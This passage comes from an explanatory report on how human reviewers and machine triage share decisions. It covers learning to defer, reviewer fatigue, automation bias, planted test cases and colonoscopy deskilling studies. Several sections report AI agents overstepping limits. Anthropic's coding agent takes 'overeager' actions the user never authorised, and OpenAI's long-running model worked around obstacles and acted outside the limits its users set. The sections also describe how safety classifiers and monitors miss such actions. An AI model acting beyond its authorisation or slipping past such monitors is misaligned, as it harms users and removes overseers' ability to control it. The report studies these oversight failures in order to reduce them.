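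The headline error rates also count an unnecessary referral and a missed disease equally, so the fall from 4 to 3.5 per cent doesn't show whether the network and doctors together missed fewer serious cases. The researchers simulated the division using grades that doctors had already given, so they did not observe how doctors behave when every image they review is hard.

### Models that learn when to hand over a case

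Researchers now call this problem *learning to defer*, which means training a model both to make decisions and to hand some of them to a person. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Engineers can train the classifier and the handover rule together, or keep an existing classifier and train only the rule. An organisation that buys its classifier from another company will usually have to use the second approach.

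When several reviewers are available, the model must learn which one to rely on as well as when to defer. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that learning both can seriously damage the classifier's own predictions, and they propose a training method that picks out one reliable expert for each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* addresses the related problem that a few experts may be the best choice for most cases. Strictly following such a model's assignments would overload the best reviewer.

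A handover rule fitted to one group of reviewers may also work badly after staff change, especially if experienced reviewers have left. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) offers a method that needs no such training and doesn't depend on a particular model or group of experts. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers.

Much of the earlier work assigned a fixed penalty to each human review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) objects that most companies have a fixed team, such as a fraud investigation unit, which can settle only so many cases an hour. The penalty for sending one more case then depends on how busy the team is. In a standard model of a queue, if a reviewer can settle 12 cases an hour and receives nine, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 20 minutes. That average rises to one hour if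 the reviewer receives 11 cases an hour, and to two hours at 11.5. Each extra case delays all the cases behind it, including dangerous ones.

A correctly flagged case can still be missed if human review comes too late. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in an instant-payment system, where a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst reaches it before a time limit. The simulation also addresses a gap in real banks' records, which don't show whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent and are therefore a poor basis for estimating *e* on similar cases.

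A tired reviewer also corrects fewer errors, which lowers *r*. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for the reviewer's accumulated workload by sending difficult cases to a reviewer who is still fresh and leaving the machine to handle cases that arrive when the reviewer is exhausted. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies similar ideas to people who supervise AI agents. This is a sensible way to get the most from one reviewer, but if a potentially disastrous case comes up late in the shift, the organisation should find a second reviewer rather than let the machine decide.

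Better sorting can't make up for poor reviewers, however. In the environmental case study, simulated reviewers were right only 70 per cent of the time. A sorting rule that accounted for this sent them 37 per cent of cases instead of 44 and reduced costs by about a fifth, but the combined system still got only 84 per cent of decisions right. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas real reviewers tend to make them on the same confusing cases. A rule that assumes random mistakes will therefore overrate human review on cases where the machine also performs poorly.

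### What fewer false positives cost in missed errors

Anthropic's figures for its coding agent show the downside of a filter that flags fewer actions. The agent's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, lets some routine actions through by fixed rules and sends the rest to a classifier. The classifier starts with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter would block an action, a slower check reasons through the same material and may clear it.

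Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
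| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the slower check reduced mistaken blocks from 850 to 40, but misses among the 52 overeager actions rose from about three to about nine. The slower check reviews only actions the fast filter has flagged, so it can add misses but not remove them. The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction, because nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

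The sample is also weak because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

By the measure used in the break-even rule, the slower check upheld the fast filter's flag on about 89 per cent of the overeager actions it had caught, close to the 90 per cent in the worked example. If users had judged the fast filter's flags themselves, they would have had to reject 89 per cent of the dangerous actions to do as well. A careful engineer might manage that, but Anthropic's paid testers rejected a far smaller share, even when the commands were obviously dangerous.

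Anthropic had a practical reason to accept the extra misses. In a session with 300 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 25, more than the 20 blocks at which the program returns to manual prompts. Adding the slower check would reduce that to about one. Users who faced frequent mistaken blocks might have switched off the checks, as many had done with the old prompts.

Newer results don't replace the 17 per cent figure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran artificial attacks against the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version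 had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 per cent as a miss rate for ordinary use.

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder material. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37 per cent never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules let them through. Among the actions it scored, the classifier missed 70 per cent of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, which describes a different workload. But it suggests that a miss rate measured on everyday work is little guide to the miss rate when instructions are unclear, which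 is when an organisation may most want a person to check.

A stricter threshold usually reduces misses but increases false positives, while better information can reduce both. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 102 dangerous coding tasks, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command ran. When the model judged from the conversation alone, harm occurred in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. When it was given a short report of what each command had done in a sealed copy of the workspace, harm fell to 7.8 per cent and mistaken blocks to 1 per cent.

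Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested auto mode on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval step. Their version used another company's model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't describe Anthropic's product as sold. They designed both the winning method and the set of twins, and nobody else has repeated the comparison yet. The winning method works only for actions that a computer can rehearse and undo; a bank, for example, can't find out whether a transfer is fraudulent by trying it in a sealed copy of its system. But the result suggests that an organisation with too many false positives should ask what information its filter lacks before making it more lenient.

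### How serious errors escape sorting

Triage by uncertainty fails when the machine gives a wrong decision a low chance of error. Engineers try to prevent this by calibrating the scores, so that among 1,000 decisions with a stated 1 per cent chance of error, about ten are wrong. Raghu and colleagues had to correct their network's scores because neural networks are often badly calibrated. Even good calibration only makes the error rate right on average. It doesn't measure how serious each error is, so the ten could be trivial refunds or the worst decisions of the year.

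In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked for a clean-up without meaning anything so drastic. In the terms of the triage rule, the classifier got *h* right and *e* wrong. A system that scored the two separately could send very harmful actions to a human reviewer even when it rated the user's consent as fairly certain.

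A second check can also miss the same things as the first. Anthropic's fast filter and slower check receive the same material and differ only in their final instruction, so both lack the same information. Anthropic's August experiment suggests that people miss some of the same things too. The testers rejected 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so a human reviewer placed after the classifier would have helped least with the dangerous commands it missed.

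Some harm is invisible in any single case. Suppose a billing program overcharges 200,000 customers by $3 each. No single bill justifies a $30 review, so under the triage rule no person checks any of them, and the customers lose $600,000. To catch this, someone has to group the cases before applying the rule. An AI agent's actions also have to be grouped, because a long series of steps can lead to a result the user would have refused even if each step is reasonable on its own.

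When a new kind of case arrives, a low score may only mean that the cases used to build the score included nothing like it. An organisation can't estimate *e* without past outcomes for such cases. It may not learn that it has missed something unless people also check a sample of the decisions that the machine settled alone.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has applied triage to coding agents on a scale too large for routine human review. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), by March 2026 the company had spent five months monitoring tens of millions of runs by the agents its own staff use. At one minute each, reviewing even ten million runs would take one person more than 80 working years.

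At OpenAI, an AI model read each full conversation after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes, it assigned a category and severity level and sent suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, reached moderate severity, and the company's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from OpenAI's own tests, and no conversation outside those tests reached the highest level.

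These figures measure how far triage can reduce the human workload, but not how many serious errors it misses. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, as well as others. But employees report only what they notice, and they may well miss the same subtle problems that a model reading the full record misses. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but at this volume that could still mean thousands of runs.

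Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. They occurred during limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits its users had set. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, although no one would have approved the whole sequence. The model was thus both a new kind of case and a source of harm visible only across many steps, and OpenAI paused access to it.

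Before restoring limited access, the company trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run as it happens. The March monitor read whole sessions only after they had finished, and a run can now last for days or weeks. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

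OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gives no counts, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The replays also tested the safeguards against kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence that the safeguards would catch an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI says limited, closely watched use revealed the original problems, which is a reason to have people monitor any new system closely until its typical failures are known.

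In March, suspicious cases went to specialist teams with no stake in the agent's task. Under the July arrangement, the user makes the final judgment on whether to resume a paused session. The user knows the task better than those teams did, but also wants it finished. OpenAI says it made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection. It has not published how often users resume sessions they should have stopped.

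## Why reviewers miss serious errors, and what keeps them alert

In the monthly worked example, the filter helped because reviewers with fewer flags caught 85 per cent of the serious errors they were given, instead of 60 per cent. Whether real reviewers would improve that much depends on why they were missing errors. Psychologists distinguish four causes: attention fades over a long watch, people overlook things that rarely turn up, they stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they follow its suggestions even when it is wrong. A shorter queue should help with some of these but could make others worse.

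### Fading attention

In the Second World War, British radar operators on long watches sometimes missed the faint echoes of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in a laboratory test and published the results in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

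The double jump in Mackworth's experiment is over in a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it, but most flagged cases stay on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. Mackworth's result therefore applies most directly to people who watch a live system, such as a developer following a coding agent. Reviewers who can take their time may also tire, as the fall in rejections after 50 permission prompts suggests, but they can look at a case again before deciding.

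### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear, even when they can look for as long as they like. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

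Experienced professionals also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases its 14 radiologists read contained cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists and each of the other eight by at least one.

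The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists in the laboratory knew someone was scoring them, and they had no other patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably doesn't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should be more careful when they believe they are reading real patients' scans. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the other differences as causes.

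A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, or simply by calling more of the doubtful cases dangerous. The second way also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer calls dangerous and *F* the share of harmless cases that the reviewer calls dangerous. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

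*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds apart, and

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

measures how reluctant the reviewer is to raise the alarm.

In the mammogram study, radiologists wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the healthy planted cases in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Treating all the radiologists as one reader gives a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a *c* of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory. On this rough calculation, the radiologists in the laboratory were both readier to flag a case and somewhat better at telling cancers from healthy cases. An employer can lower *c* by telling reviewers to be stricter, but can't raise *d′* with an instruction.

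Reviewers can miss a rare kind of error even when they often see other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the research paper on these data, reports that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A fraud team that often sees stolen cards may therefore still overlook a kind of fraud that comes up once a year.

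Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. The result surprised the researchers. It relies on self-reports, and the rare-target group had only 27 people. If others confirm it, more varied work might reduce both the misses caused by rarity and the decline over a long watch.

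### Machines that are usually right

Automation complacency means checking a system less closely because it has usually been right. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally failed to correct a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers with the constant system noticed about a third of its failures, while the others noticed about four-fifths.

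The volunteers noticed nearly all the failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended partly on how busy people divided their attention. They shifted it away from the part of the job that seemed to be working without them, which is usually sensible. A reviewer who only checks flags has less reason to do this than a developer who is writing code while an agent works in another window.

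Radiologists may relax in a similar way when software finds nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. Ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Taib and colleagues call this automation bias, but looking less carefully where the AI has marked nothing fits the definition of complacency just as well. The study was small and included far more AI errors than readers would meet at work, so the size of the drop in ordinary practice is uncertain.

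American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34 per cent of 230 American bank professionals surveyed chose reviewers' deference to machines as the human factor that most threatened their AI safeguards. This was the most common answer, ahead of misaligned incentives and lack of skills. The survey did not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

### Wrong advice

Automation bias goes further than complacency, because the person follows the machine against other evidence or their own judgment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

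| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one. As Sánchez points out, a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 is much worse than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The gap also combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the cases correctly unaided, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

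Wrong advice from people can mislead reviewers too. In another experiment covered in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

A randomised trial gives reason to doubt that training keeps reviewers alert to serious errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for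 three of the six cases.

Three physicians then graded the answers on both reasoning and diagnosis, without knowing which group was which. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

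These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably even greater.

Like the mammogram experiment, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without advice. It also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped a little or not at all. But it is good evidence that a 20-hour course isn't a sufficient safeguard, because the physicians' scores fell when the advice contained serious errors, even though they were free to ignore it.

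### What a shorter queue changes

The experiments suggest that filtering out most of the harmless flags, as in the worked example, would affect each of the four causes of misses differently.

| Cause of misses | Likely effect of filtering | Closest evidence from people who review |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Helps if each person spends less time reviewing | Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on |
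| Rare errors | Helps, because errors make up more of the queue | Radiologists missed fewer cancers when half the cases contained one |
| Automation complacency | May get worse, because the flags are right more often | Breast screening readers missed more cancers where the AI had marked nothing |
| Automation bias | No direct help, and possible harm if reviewers see the filter's verdict | Radiologists and physicians did worse with wrong advice |

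Filtering the queue helps reviewers stay attentive when they divide their day between review and other work. The filtered queue in the example is work for only about four full-time staff, but if those four do nothing else, they each spend as many hours a day reviewing as before.

In the example, prevalence rises from 0.8 per cent to 7.2 per cent, but errors are still rare by laboratory standards. Dewis and colleagues used 10 per cent as their *low* prevalence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when prevalence is 10 per cent or below. The radiologists improved when prevalence rose from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent, an increase few filters could produce.

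Extra time alone does not reliably help either. Researchers have tried making people wait before they answer, splitting each picture into two halves, and using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts they have not looked at. None of these got rid of the low-prevalence effect. In the worked example, the reviewer would make better use of the 20 minutes per flag by gathering new information than by looking longer at the same screen.

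The kind of harm that complacency and automation bias cause depends on what the machine suggests. If most flags are correct, as with OpenAI's image classifier, a reviewer who trusts the machine too much will confirm a false positive, and an innocent person may lose their account. If the machine proposes actions and is nearly always right, as a good coding agent is, an overly trusting reviewer will approve a dangerous action.

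Direct tests on people who review flags answer only part of this question. The Dutch intensive care trial and Yan's experiment with permission prompts both shortened the queue. Prescribing improved in the Dutch trial, but Yan's experiment showed no visible gain. Neither study separated the causes of misses, so they don't show whether prevalence, workload or alert content made the difference. The experiments on rarity and wrong advice isolated a cause, or nearly did, but they didn't involve a filter.

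### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known error that an organisation secretly puts into a reviewer's queue. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used planted cases to measure what share of errors people catch. Ordinary review can't measure this because nobody knows how many errors there were. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, since they make errors less rare and interrupt long runs of correct output.

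Airports use the method routinely. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the item learns immediately that it was fictional. American screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard have to take remedial training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note that planted targets have so far been used mainly for training and monitoring, and ask whether they also help people find real targets.

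Their first experiment suggests that they can. The 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. In one half of the experiment, each student received 50 extra displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 real ones or grouped in the middle. Students found more of the real targets in that half and spent about 8 per cent longer on displays with no target. False alarms stayed very low, so the students had not simply become more willing to report a target.

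The second experiment revealed a serious limitation. Students now looked for either a T or an O, and one letter appeared more often in the planted cases. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets drew students' gaze towards similar shapes without making the search more thorough, which may explain this result. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so planted cases may help reviewers catch familiar errors but do little to help them catch new ones.

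Planting targets worked less well in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which compared two ways of reading simulated scans, 4 per cent of which contained a target. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, but with so many planted targets added that 44 per cent of the images contained one. In the more realistic of the two experiments, planting raised both detection and false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In the simpler experiment, people also took longer to clear an image with planting (22.8 seconds) than without (13.5 seconds). Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

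The participants were untrained, however, and only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment. Earlier studies with baggage screeners and with cytologists, who look for cancerous cells under a microscope, were more favourable. A burst of images with frequent targets made people better at telling images with targets from those without, as well as readier to raise the alarm. Chen and Howe note that the effects wear off within a few dozen images, so an organisation would need to repeat the burst often.

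Planting enough cases to change how common errors seem takes a lot of work. In the scattered version of the students' task, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target to 25 per cent. To reach that share in the worked example's original queue of 20,000 flags, the organisation would have to plant about 6,450 convincing errors a month, which would take reviewers another 538 hours. In the filtered queue of 2,000, it would have to plant about 475, which would take another 158 hours. Filtering greatly reduces the work, but producing 475 realistic errors a month would still be demanding.

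Measuring performance takes fewer planted cases, but results from only a few can be misleading. If a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors receives eight planted ones a month, she will catch four or fewer about one month in five by chance alone. A manager who sent her for retraining after each such month would mostly be reacting to chance. Pooling results across a team or over several months gives a much better estimate.

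Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases. If fictional guns have unnaturally sharp edges, or planted accounts have only a few days of history, reviewers can score well by spotting fakes while still missing real errors. None of the radiologists in the mammogram study reported recognising a planted case, but each saw only about eight over nine months, and these were real scans with invented names. A screener who gets immediate feedback on every fictional threat has many more chances to learn what they look like. An organisation can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which cases were planted, and by comparing their scores on old and new designs of planted cases.

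Planted cases also need safeguards. The hospital had to keep the fictitious patients out of official reports, and a bank that planted a fraudulent transfer without a similar safeguard could end up paying it.

To test for automation bias, the planted case must also come with a wrong suggestion from the machine, as in the trials with physicians, because a reviewer who finds every unlabelled error may still accept a confident false explanation. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends that banks plant errors in AI output, rotate reviewers between teams and appoint a weekly "AI skeptic". These suggestions are plausible, but they are a consultant's advice, not the results of a trial.

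### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's answer can't anchor on it. Deciding first also leaves a record of every disagreement, which someone else can examine. Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses before they consult an AI system, but says the effect of this on diagnosis is untested.

Committing to a judgment before seeing automated advice does not seem to fully protect people from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered first on their own, again after seeing a language model's output, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the output was biased, the second answer often stayed the same or got worse, and the model's reasoning did not help. The evidence for incomplete protection comes from the answers that got worse, since physicians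 who kept their first answer may have been right to resist the output.

Judging first could also make people too attached to their own opinion. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. They scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. One explanation the researchers offer, but did not test, is that physicians clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. If so, asking for a judgment first might protect reviewers from the machine's errors but lead them to make more of their own.

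Reviewers of flagged cases also know that a machine has already found each case suspicious, which exposes them to automation bias. An organisation can hide the score and the reason for the flag, but it can hide the flag itself only by mixing in cases the machine did not flag. This would weaken automation bias, but adding 2,000 such cases to the worked example's filtered queue would double the work and cut prevalence from 7.2 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, bringing back some of the low-prevalence effect.

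It may be easier to warn reviewers when the machine's advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained serious errors on three of them. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

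This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can reduce the harm of wrong advice, although the interval includes a very small benefit. The trial tested the two parts of the warning together, so either could have produced the gain. The light also showed physicians which recommendations to distrust, rather than just reminding them to pay attention. That works only when the other models detect the error. If they all make the same mistake, the light will be green and may make the physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

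### Shorter shifts and approval of plans

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour's rest kept up their performance. For a reviewer, the rest can be a different kind of work. Staff who investigate difficult cases for part of the day could review flags in short spells in between. This would suit a plan to redeploy reviewers better than a plan to keep a small team on the queue full-time. The drawbacks are the time lost in switching between tasks and the need to train more people in both. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to spot when an individual's performance dips and a break is due, so these cases could also show how long each spell should be.

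Shorter review sessions do not reduce the misses caused by rare errors or wrong advice. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so a break every half-hour could have prevented only a small share of their misses.

With coding agents, a user can approve a plan at the start instead of each step. This should help reviewers catch serious errors, because people are more likely to miss errors that are rare. If one step in a 60-step task is dangerous, a user who approves every step sees one dangerous prompt in 60, while a user who approves the plan sees a single prompt that includes the dangerous step. Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, though that doesn't show that they caught more errors.

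Approving a plan also protects only against dangers the plan shows. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble when it met an obstacle and kept looking for ways around it, which nobody could have seen in a plan beforehand. A user who approves plans therefore still needs something to stop the agent when it departs from them, particularly before an irreversible step.

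## Whether skill fades when routine review stops

Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It develops more slowly than inattention and is harder to notice, because a reviewer who no longer recognises an error doesn't know she has missed it. A break or a shorter shift can restore a tired reviewer's attention but not her lost knowledge. People first worried about skill fade in automated factories and cockpits. Newer evidence comes mainly from doctors and programmers, whose work differs in important ways from reviewing flagged decisions.

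### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run automated processes such as industrial plants. She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to check that the system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

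Taking over from an automated system when it fails is harder than the work the system normally does. The operator has to diagnose the fault, which requires knowing how the process behaves, and then stabilize the process by hand. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) points out that an operator who has only been monitoring also needs time to switch to controlling.

The last premise is that people keep these skills by using them. An operator who adjusts a valve hundreds of times a week learns how the plant responds and can recall it quickly in an emergency. Once a machine adjusts the valve, the operator loses that practice and is less skilled when an emergency requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors will not. Because the most reliable systems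 give people the least practice, they may need the most spending on training.

It is doubtful that reviewing routine flags gives people the kind of practice Bainbridge's argument assumes. Her plant operators lost practice because they stopped controlling the plant. When a filter shortens reviewers' queues, they stop dismissing thousands of harmless flags, which may or may not have taught them much. They were also already monitoring a machine, and Bainbridge thought that even an experienced operator could become inexperienced by only monitoring. Her argument is therefore a better reason to have people decide some cases from scratch than to keep them reviewing routine flags.

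### Two studies of colonoscopy

An endoscopist performing a colonoscopy examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each rise of one percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

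Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres joined a trial in which AI software was used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

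*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so they don't come from rival groups.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
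| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
| Timing of the later unassisted cases | AI-free days, with AI in use on other days | After the AI had gone |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
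| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76–1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that detection became less likely. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a five-point rise, but the experienced group, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, was also large enough to reveal a serious fall. A simple calculation that ignores differences between doctors gives a more than 90% chance of revealing a drop as large as the Polish one. The result for inexperienced doctors is much less certain because they performed only 476 of the planned 688 colonoscopies in the last phase, and three of the seven doctors contributed only 14, 17 and 25.

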